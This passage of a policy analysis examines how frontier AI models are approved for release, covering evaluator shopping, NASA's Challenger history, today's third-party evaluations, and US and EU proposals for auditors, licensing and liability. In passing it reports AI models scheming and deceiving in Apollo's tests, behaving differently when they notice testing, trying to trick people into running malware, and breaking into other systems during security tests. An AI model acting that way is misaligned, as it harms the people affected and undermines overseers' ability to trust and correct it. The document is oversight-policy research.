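The supposed benefit, however, rests on Gandjour's assumptions that faulty devices cause 300 to 2,500 deaths a year in Germany and that the new law prevents three quarters of them. Official reports recorded an average of only 17 such deaths a year, though Gandjour gives good reasons to think that many went unreported. The model is more useful as a reminder that refusing or delaying a safe product can also kill people. We cannot tell from it whether the rules against shopping were worthwhile, because the EU introduced them along with stricter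 evidence requirements and tougher standards for notified bodies.

AI regulators could face a similar shortage if they raised the standards for evaluators without giving new evaluators time to qualify. Developers would then wait longer for approval, even if the law required it from only one evaluator.

### NASA before and after Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Heimann examined how far NASA's organisation was to blame. In Heimann's analysis, requiring every office to certify a shuttle as ready puts the offices in series and guards against unsafe launches, while letting any one office clear it puts them in parallel and guards against needless delays. An agency that wants to reduce both errors must combine the two structures, which takes more staff.

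In Heimann's account, delays and high costs became harder to defend politically after the Apollo moon landings, and NASA weakened the serial checks that had protected it against unsafe launches. Its reliability and quality staff had shrunk by about 70% since 1970. William Rogers's presidential commission on the Challenger accident contrasted the shuttle era with the "extensive and redundant safety program" of the Apollo years, in a passage the National Academies quoted. At two NASA centres, safety offices reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check.

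This explanation fits the staffing cuts better than it fits the launch decision. NASA still required its contractors to agree that the shuttle was ready, so Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had an effective veto. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying because cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. NASA managers challenged them. Under pressure from NASA, its most important customer, Thiokol's management then overruled the engineers and recommended launching. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the discussion, and the senior officials who made the final decision did not hear about the engineers' objections.

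In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered another explanation, which she called the normalisation of deviance. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights that returned safely, and over several years engineers and managers came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. NASA strengthened its safety organisation after the accident, but it came to accept another recurring fault, insulating foam that broke off during launch, and lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Another serial check would have helped only if its reviewers doubted that the risks everyone else had accepted were acceptable.

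Heimann's *The control of the use of beneficial but potentially dangerous technologies* compares NASA's record with the FDA's handling of new AIDS drugs. It covers both kinds of error, but two agencies are too few to separate the effects of structure from those of budgets, leadership and politics, which were changing at the same time.

The choice of cases also affects which approval rule looks better. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. The previous 24 had all landed safely after similar reviews, but they attracted far less investigation. A needless postponement would not lead to a presidential commission either, so NASA's record draws attention to false approvals. The published record on ethics review of multi-site research has the opposite bias, because much of it comes from researchers whose studies were held up. An AI law based only on NASA's record would probably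 give more overseers a veto than one based only on the record of multi-site research, which would probably remove vetoes.

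## Who chooses the evaluators of frontier AI today

In late 2026, the developer of a frontier model usually decides whether outsiders test it before release, which ones do, and how long they get. None of the main outside evaluators can block a release, so their work is poor evidence about either approval rule. But it shows how much choice developers would have if a law required one evaluator's approval and changed nothing else.

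### Access by invitation

OpenAI's safety framework lets OpenAI decide whether to use outside evaluators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's promise to work with them if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". The assessment gave OpenAI 25% for its commitments to have third parties replicate its evaluations.

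Government testers also depend on developers to invite them. The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand an unreleased model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests such models under agreements with developers. By its own count, cited by the certification company AI CERTs, CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations. It did not need an invitation to test models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, because DeepSeek had published the weights. But evaluators can test published weights only after release, so a bad result comes too late to prevent it.

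Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time before releases, sometimes days instead of weeks. Several testers often share one connection to the model with a cap on its use, so they cannot run large tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to voluntary access, which means that "you have to stay on their good side". These are a few testers' accounts, and nobody has published figures on how testing time has changed. If they are typical, false approvals are more likely even if standards stay the same, because testers who run out of time find fewer dangerous capabilities.

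Most outside evaluators have also lacked access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), so they could not easily judge whether internal safeguards were adequate. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. Readers of a published evaluation often can't tell whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings.

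The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can evaluate frontier AI, and that their results are hard to compare because technical standards are lacking. This makes it easier for developers to look for an evaluator who will give them a favourable result.

Outside evaluators also do different jobs. A Redwood Research researcher who posts on LessWrong as Buck distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. METR and the UK institute generate facts when they test a model for dangerous capabilities. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it analysed evidence that came largely from Anthropic, so a second reviewer would have been exposed to any errors in that evidence too.

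### Who pays and who publishes

Anthropic does not pay METR, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. METR turns down donations from AI companies and their employees. Its funding comes from individuals, charities and public bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute, so METR and the institute are not fully independent of each other, even if both are independent of Anthropic.

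Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can require redactions in a few preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. These terms are better than some earlier ones. METR's August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication.

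Anthropic's other main arrangement is with the consulting firm Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for evaluators who work inside AI companies. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding was one of the reforms that together made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest.

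Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is probably large enough to meet the second condition. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be about 0.3% of the firm's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But the two companies also formed a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, Anthropic's model, and a damaging safety report could hurt those sales.

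Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The evaluators have similar access but less authority. A public agency sends the bank examiners and can order the bank to change, whereas Anthropic itself chose METR and Accenture, and neither can order it to change.

Personal ties have also drawn criticism. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. METR had helped investigate how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has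 always been small and that people from the leading companies are well qualified to evaluate models.

### What happens after a bad finding

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the report published with the model in May 2025, describes an unusually clear case of an evaluator refusing to approve a model. Apollo Research tested an early version and advised against releasing it, even within the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version, saying that its fixes should have dealt with at least part of the problem but that it had not asked Apollo to assess the newer version formally.

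Anthropic changed the model, published the criticism, and did not replace Apollo's verdict with a more favorable one from another evaluator, so this was not evaluator shopping. But Anthropic judged its own fix. If Apollo's approval had been required, Anthropic would have had to send the fixed model back to Apollo.

An evaluator may also reach no verdict. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports that Apollo ran preliminary tests but gave no formal assessment, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. A conjunctive rule would normally treat this as a refusal, since a required approval would be missing. Under a disjunctive rule, the developer could ignore the missing verdict and rely on another evaluator, perhaps one that took the model's good behaviour at face value.

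Evaluators without a veto rely mainly on persuasion and publicity. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and tried to trick real people into approving and running malware. The institute published the finding itself and warned readers to interpret it cautiously. The incident also shows why a verdict just before release can come too late. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argued in comments quoted by Axios that a capable, misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests.

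### Who funds the evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) mapped every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that carried it out and that organisation's funders. Developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations internally. Outside organisations did the other 166 or so, just over two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' system cards, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. Funding is concentrated in a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, significantly more than chance alone would produce.

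A small pool of evaluators limits how much a developer can shop around, but it increases the risk of shared error. In summer 2026, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a security test, reportedly because the evaluation firm Irregular had set up the test environment incorrectly. According to Transformer, a spokesperson called it the "exact same" fault that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, so one evaluator's mistake had affected tests of two competing developers' models.

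Concentrated funding does not show that funders influence results. Few organisations pay for this work, so some concentration is unsurprising. A funder could also support several evaluators without caring what they find. A count of evaluations does not measure their depth, since a day's test and a month's investigation may each count once.

The map's main limitation is that it includes only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose and the evaluations that developers cite. It can show financial dependence but not evaluator shopping, because a developer that dropped an evaluator after seeing a critical draft might mention neither the evaluator nor the draft in its system card.

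### Testing many versions and publishing the best

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues documented a related practice on LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They found that a few developers could privately test many unreleased variants of a model there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants in the months before it launched Llama 4 in April 2025.

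If all 27 variants had been equally good, the highest score would on average have been too high by about two standard deviations of the measurement error. To show that this error was large enough to matter, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 17 points apart. Some variants are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is genuine, and private testing can help a developer choose a better model to release. But readers who see one score do not know how many others the developer discarded.

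Meta also submitted a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which ranked second on LMArena. The public version later ranked 32nd. LMArena tightened its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

LMArena's operators disputed much of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They replied that every developer was free to submit variants, that their policy on private tests had been public since 2024, and that the rankings were based on millions of fresh votes. New votes gradually correct a lucky score, though they may come after the publicity around a launch. The operators refused to publish scores for unreleased models because nobody else could check those scores, but they agreed to change how they selected models for users to compare. Many of the paper's researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena has since become a company that sells evaluations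 to developers, so it also has a commercial interest.

The developers in this case submitted multiple model versions to the same judge, whereas evaluator shopping means taking one model to several judges. The statistical effect is similar because someone picks the most favourable of several noisy results. A developer could also run safety tests on many versions of a model and report only the best result, though *The Leaderboard Illusion* does not show that any developer has done so.

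### Six companies and their own auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Under its four layers, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company is to set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

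The external auditor must assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether a model is safe. A company with weak controls could pass if they worked as it had designed them to.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on the deadlines below, as reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

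| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | What it can do if managers disagree with it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must be finished |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | Which "critical areas" the controls must cover |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How demanding the standards must be |
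| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | What follows if it finds that the company has not complied |

Each company chooses and hires its own auditor. The deadline for doing so is a month before its minimum standards are due, so it could choose a sympathetic auditor first and settle the standards later. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet on time. The commitment to hire an auditor is worded more firmly but is also voluntary.

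Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the September announcement included no enforcement mechanism, although Trump called the accord "morally binding". Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the December dates did not add clear penalties either, and that the task force will now communicate with the companies through their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

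An official told Curi that the White House leaves so much to the companies because they have the most expertise in AI and can slow down their own models if they are worried. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start. Even a voluntary audit may find problems that a company then fixes, and a company that misses a public deadline risks embarrassment.

The short deadline could still cause problems, because six companies have four weeks to hire auditors in a field with few experienced ones. If they all hire the same firms, those firms' errors will affect the whole industry. If they hire newcomers, some of the first audits may be poor.

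Elon Musk has proposed that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. A competitor would have little reason to be lenient, but if its approval were required, it would have a commercial reason to refuse. The arrangement could therefore replace false approvals with false refusals.

### The government's review before release

The administration also runs a separate review of unreleased models under a June 2026 executive order. Officials finalised its framework in August but did not publish it. Transformer, drawing on news reports, calls the review nominally voluntary and says it covers models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks", neither of which the framework clearly defines. The framework exempted open-weight models, although officials were reportedly considering including them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer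 About Its Secretive Frontier AI* argues that the government could publish the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests secret.

Approval is mandatory only if developers must submit their models and wait for a yes. The known parts of the framework contain neither requirement. Officials may still be able to press a company into delaying a model, and Transformer suggests that some companies may have joined under pressure. Such pressure could amount to a veto in a particular case. But while the framework remains secret, outsiders can't check whether officials have used it this way or whether they treat all developers alike.

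The government's review and the accord's audits would cover different things. The government tests a nearly finished model for national security risks, while the auditor checks whether the company's controls work.

The timing of the government's review may also increase the danger inside AI companies, even if the review makes public release safer. Companies are reportedly encouraged to submit a model as close to release as possible and not allowed to let employees use it after that. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed out that this could lead companies to keep using earlier, less safe versions internally.

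### Has anyone shown evaluator shopping?

There is no well-documented public case of a frontier developer replacing a strict safety evaluator with a more lenient one to get a better verdict. The closest cases are Claude Opus 4, where the developer went ahead without returning to Apollo after its critical advice, and the LMArena study, where developers picked among private scores from one judge.

Developers have well-documented opportunities to influence their evaluations. They choose their evaluators, negotiate the terms in confidence and do not have to disclose the evaluators they drop. They can also affect a verdict by limiting what an evaluator sees. Buck points out that if assessors make their best guess when information is missing, a developer whose practices are worse than assessors would guess does better by disclosing little. But assessors who assume the worst can lose credibility.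 When the website AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security for disclosing little, some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible.

The incentive is probably weaker than it would be under a licensing law, since no developer needs outside approval to release a model. But a favourable report can still reassure customers and investors. IT之家 reported in October that Anthropic, then preparing to go public, had devoted much of its investor presentation to its safety measures. Mandatory audits, such as the yearly ones in Illinois' SB 315, will also give developers a legal reason to care about the verdict.

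The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that shopping is rare. Lennox detected opinion shopping using public records of auditor dismissals, and AI has no similar record. If each of the six companies hires one auditor and gets one report a year, researchers will have only six verdicts to study after the first year. With so few, they are more likely to learn about shopping from a former employee, a leaked contract or an evaluator willing to explain why an engagement ended.

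## Approval rules in AI laws and proposals

Three proposals in the US Congress would let the Commerce Department stop a dangerous AI model. They differ on who tests the model and on whether a developer must wait for approval before releasing it. None is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three and describes them as the most serious federal bills on frontier AI so far.

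### The FRONTIER Act

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies its strictest rules to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each must hire an IVO licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO judges whether the developer's safety framework and precautions are adequate, for both released models and those used only internally, and reports at least every six months. Smaller frontier developers need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own framework.

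A release does not have to wait for the IVO. If the IVO recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe its response. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. The government receives this opinion, but a negative one does not by itself stop a release. The number of outside approvals required (the k in k-of-n) is still zero, as it is under today's voluntary arrangements.

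The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement, so one official can halt a model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two original sponsors, a provisional order expires after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary makes a new finding. No other federal body could restrict a model on these grounds.

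The developer picks its IVO, and the bill's section on IVOs doesn't stop it from switching to another. The developer could not easily hide a switch that followed a bad report, because the IVO sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. But it could dismiss an IVO before the report was due. Lennox and Newton and colleagues found that when companies dismiss their auditors, late dismissals like this are the most suspicious.

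Under the bill's standard, developers could shop for a favorable IVO even if every IVO were honest. The standard treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two careful IVOs could disagree widely about this, because each must estimate both how likely a disaster is and how valuable the model will be.

One clause could partly make up for the developer's choice. The Under Secretary may, but need not, order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. The bill's July text does not restrict this assessment to the developer's own IVO, so the Under Secretary could apparently send a second IVO to repeat the first one's work, much as back-checkers repeated pollution readings in Gujarat.

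Trahan announced a revised version on 19 November 2026 in a press release carried by Targeted News Service, with the full text to follow. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July text, has not formally joined the revision. Hashim and colleagues report that it relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards, but that, unlike the July text, it would not override stronger state laws. They mention no limit on switching IVOs.

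### Licensing models, or testing them directly

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to compulsory approval. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (September 2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and wanted a law to require them. Hashim and colleagues describe the resulting bill as a full licensing regime, under which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. IVOs would do the testing. If the regulator usually accepted their conclusions, the licence would be only as strict as the IVO that tested the model. A developer that could choose its IVO would then have much more to gain from a lenient one than under FRONTIER, where it can release a model without a favourable opinion.

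The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government would supply the evaluators, so developers could not choose among them. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable, under which the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately while most other measures would wait 18 months.

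Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. FRONTIER uses the same thresholds but covers more dangers, including chemical and nuclear weapons.

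Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible policies that Congress should act on. Registering evaluators may also be a weaker check than licensing them, because a licensing authority has to judge an applicant's methods. By contrast, the US health department registered an ethics board that GAO had invented, without checking whether it existed.

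### State laws and the European Union

Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year, but a bad audit does not by itself block a release. Connecticut has chosen to pilot independent verification organizations (IVOs). A pilot will involve too few companies to show whether IVOs prevent disasters, but it could record every application, refusal and change of verifier, which nobody now does for AI.

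California's failed SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection against injury lawsuits. A developer would have needed only one certificate and could have chosen the certifier. No certifier could have blocked a release, but a refusal would have left the developer without the legal protection.

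Under the EU AI Act, developers assess their own systems for most of the uses it classifies as high-risk, such as hiring or marking exams. Some biometric systems, which identify or categorise people by physical traits, need a certificate from a notified body, and the developer may choose any that qualifies. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, however, the law assigns a public authority to certify it instead.

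Applicants must declare that they have not filed the same application with another notified body. Notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they refuse or withdraw. Neither rule affects most frontier developers directly, because general-purpose models need no certificate. The European Commission can evaluate those models itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one.

| Law or proposal | Approval needed before release | Outside reviewer | Who can block |
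|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | None | IVO hired by the developer | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | IVOs | Federal regulator |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Model must meet government standards | Government evaluators | Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft bill | None | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Federal government, for imminent risk |
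| Illinois SB 315 | None | Auditor hired by the developer | Nobody, through the audit |
| California SB 813 (failed) | None | Private body chosen by the developer | Nobody, through certification |
| EU AI Act, some biometric systems | One certificate | Usually a notified body chosen by the developer | Notified body, or national authorities later |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | None | No compulsory certifier | European Commission |

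None of these texts requires several independent reviewers to approve the same model for the same danger. The practical dispute is over who picks the single reviewer and what the government can do if that reviewer is wrong.

### The case for letting developers choose

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) proposes a market of private regulators, which Bova and colleagues later modelled. In the original proposal, AI companies may choose which licensed regulator they use.

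They argue that most people who understand advanced AI work in the private sector, and that a private regulator can pay enough to recruit them. It can also change its tests as soon as models change, while a government agency may need months or years to rewrite a rule. Competition gives each regulator a reason to invest in better methods, because one that achieves the same safety at lower cost will attract more clients. A developer can also leave a slow or incompetent regulator. The government has to know whether each regulator's clients meet the government's targets, such as a maximum accident rate, but not how best to test a model. It can revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

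Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary system in which developers certified by a licensed private body gain protection from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. If the government revokes a body's licence for negligence, every developer that body certified loses this protection. A careful developer therefore has a reason to avoid a lenient body, even if certification there would be easier, because another client's disaster could end its own protection.

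Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, takes a similar view and welcomed FRONTIER as a way to build a "competitive marketplace of independent verifiers". Nat Purser, director of US policy at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's auditing provisions in comments published by Capitol Releases but still wanted improvements.

Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary schemes better than mandatory ones. A developer that needs a certificate to operate may not care whether anyone believes it, unlike the sponsors in Lerner and Tirole's model. Legal protection can create the same problem in a voluntary scheme, since a certificate that deters lawsuits is valuable even if customers ignore it.

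The threat of losing a licence is also less effective against rare disasters than against frequent accidents. Suppose each client of a strict verifier has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and each client of a lenient verifier has a 2% chance. If each verifier has three clients for five years, the strict one has a 93% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 74% chance. A clean record multiplies the odds that a verifier is strict by only about 1.26.

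Under FRONTIER, an IVO can lose its licence before any disaster occurs. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the models the IVO verified lack adequate precautions, unless the IVO identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. An IVO can also lose its licence for misleading the government or using obsolete methods. These are better grounds than an accident record, but applying them takes the technical expertise that the market was supposed to supply. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, questions how fully the bill sets up the office that would apply them.

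A regulator may also hesitate to revoke a licence if few verifiers remain. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its criminal conviction over Enron, the number of large international audit firms fell from five to four. Three years later, US prosecutors settled a tax-shelter case against KPMG amid widespread concern that losing another large firm would harm the audit market. Regulators would find it similarly hard to close an AI verifier that had half the industry as clients.

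### Compulsory insurance

An essay from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) proposes compulsory insurance as an alternative. If the law required developers to have sufficient liability cover before releasing a model, one insurer's agreement to provide it would be enough. Approval would be disjunctive, as it is with licensed auditors, but an insurer that wrongly approved a model could have to pay for the damage.

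Clients would still shop around, because insurers' estimates of a model's risk would differ and the one with the lowest estimate could offer the lowest premium. But insurers who kept winning clients by underestimating risk would lose money, so they would have a reason to raise their prices or inspect more carefully. An auditor paid a flat fee has no such reason unless it expects to lose its licence, its reputation or a lawsuit.

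This incentive weakens once the potential damage exceeds the policy's limit. Suppose a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $20 billion disaster, and its developer has $2 billion of cover. Halving the risk would save society an expected $100 million a year, but the insurer only $10 million. The insurer would therefore have no financial reason to spend $20 million enforcing a safety measure that halved the risk, even though society would gain five times that amount. Requiring developers to buy more cover would help if insurers were willing to sell it.

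In nuclear power, private insurance can run out quickly. American reactor operators must buy about $500 million of insurance per site, and after a serious accident the whole industry contributes to a pool of roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who paid for any damage beyond that.

Evidence on whether insurers make their customers safer is mixed. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can act as effective private regulators, for example by inspecting premises and rewarding precautions. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do little to reduce risk and can instead raise prices, exclude dangers from a policy or accept the losses. Insurance seems more promising for frequent AI harms, such as fraud, than for an unprecedented catastrophe, because frequent harms give insurers past claims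 to learn from.

### Government as the tester

A government tester does not depend on developers for business, and they cannot replace it after a bad result. It can also use classified information about weapons or hostile states. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in a letter that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards. They also wanted compulsory, independent audits, which private firms could in principle carry out. Public standards and public testing are separate choices, although SAFE combines them.

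Government testing removes competition for clients but not other reasons for leniency. State bank examiners were more lenient when local unemployment rose, even though the banks had not hired them. An administration that wanted a national AI company to stay ahead of foreign rivals could put similar pressure on its evaluators. It could also delay approval for a company it disliked. If the government's test were the only one, approval decisions would depend entirely on whether its methods were sound.

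The strongest arguments are therefore capacity for licensed verifiers and independence for public testers. Governments could get some of both by paying private experts and assigning their work, but that arrangement would need its own safeguards.

### Assigning and rating evaluators

Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 warns of "evaluator shopping". The most direct remedy is for a public body to choose each reviewer at random from qualified candidates with no conflicts of interest. The developer must also be unable to dismiss reviewers, or it could keep dismissing them until it got a lenient one.

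Assignment is the best supported of these safeguards. Gujarat's experiment sharply reduced false pollution reports, though it combined assignment with central payment and back-checks. In a laboratory experiment published in 2004, Brian Mayhew and Joel Pike found that auditors compromised their independence less often when investors, rather than managers, could hire and fire them.

South Korea's financial regulator has long designated auditors for some companies. Jeong-Bon Kim and Cheong Yi found in 2009 that these companies made smaller accounting adjustments of the kind managers can manipulate than companies that chose their own auditors. The regulator did not pick the companies at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap. A later reform extended designation to listed companies generally, requiring them to accept a designated auditor for three years after choosing their own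 for six.

Assignment can be politically difficult. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for Al Franken's amendment, under which a board would have assigned credit raters to new structured securities. The final law ordered a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never introduced the scheme.

Rating the evaluators would also help. A regulator could repeat some of their tests, or give them models with planted faults, and publish how well each evaluator performed. Developers who choose their own evaluators might use these ratings to avoid the best ones, but a regulator that assigns the work can give those evaluators more of it.

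Evidence from company auditing offers some support for this kind of oversight. A US regulator inspects firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but some foreign governments kept its inspectors out. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors the regulator could inspect issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in internal controls than those it could not. Countries that admitted inspectors may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that auditors are stricter when someone can check their work.

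### Paying evaluators

Under pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund and a public body pays the reviewers, so reviewers don't negotiate fees with the companies they judge. Pooled fees are most useful alongside assignment, and the main evidence for them is the Gujarat experiment, which tested the two together.

A weaker rule lets the developer pay its auditor but forbids basing the fee on the result. FRONTIER applies this rule to its yearly compliance audits. Its section on IVOs has no such rule and leaves their independence to conflict-of-interest regulations that the Under Secretary must write. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's draft also lets AI companies pay evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the findings.

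A ban on success fees stops the crudest arrangements, such as one device certifier's reported offer to charge only if a product passed. It doesn't stop a reviewer from trying to please a client in the hope of a contract next year. American professional rules already forbid accountants to charge success fees for audits, yet Lennox and later researchers found opinion shopping there. The ban is worth having because it has almost no drawbacks, but the evidence gives little reason to rely on it.

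### Disclosing refusals and banning parallel applications

A developer that must disclose refusals, withdrawals and dismissed reviewers cannot present its fourth attempt at approval as its first. The next reviewer can investigate earlier objections, and researchers can look for patterns. The EU AI Act requires notified bodies to tell one another about refusals, which is more reliable than asking applicants to disclose them. FRONTIER's simultaneous reports serve a similar purpose, but only after an IVO has written a report.

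There is moderate evidence that disclosure helps detect shopping but only weak evidence that it helps prevent it, because Lennox used public records of auditor dismissals to find shopping that had happened despite those records. Disclosure also has to cover engagements that end before a verdict.

A ban on parallel applications stops a developer from trying several reviewers at once and keeping the best result, but the developer can still try them one after another. In the earlier example with unlimited retries, 40% of dangerous models would still get through, though more slowly. To reduce that share, the law would have to make a refusal binding, send repeat applications back to the same reviewer, or require the developer to fix the fault before reapplying.

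The evidence that a ban works on its own is poor, since Europe's earlier ban for medical devices did not stop the reporters with the invented hip implant.

### Making evaluators liable

If people harmed by a dangerous model can sue the evaluator that negligently approved it, the evaluator has a reason to be careful even when the developer would prefer leniency. FRONTIER would instead make licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence".

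The case for immunity is reasonable because a single disaster could bankrupt any evaluator, and few firms may enter the market if they face unlimited claims. Fear of lawsuits could also make evaluators refuse to approve safe models. But immunity removes one of the few financial penalties for approving an unsafe model and leaves licence revocation as the main deterrent.

Research from auditing and credit rating supports both concerns. Marshall Geiger and K. Raghunandan found that after a 1995 US law made it harder for investors to sue auditors, auditors gave fewer warnings to companies that were about to go bankrupt. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found that after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 increased credit rating agencies' exposure to lawsuits, the agencies gave lower corporate bond ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative. Both studies compare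 periods before and after a law, so other changes may have contributed. Together they suggest that liability changes how strict reviewers are without necessarily making them more accurate.

A middle course would be to hold evaluators liable for negligence up to a fixed limit, perhaps a multiple of their fee. That would make careless work expensive without risking a firm's bankruptcy over one honest mistake. No frontier AI evaluator has worked under such a rule, so any limit chosen now would be a guess.

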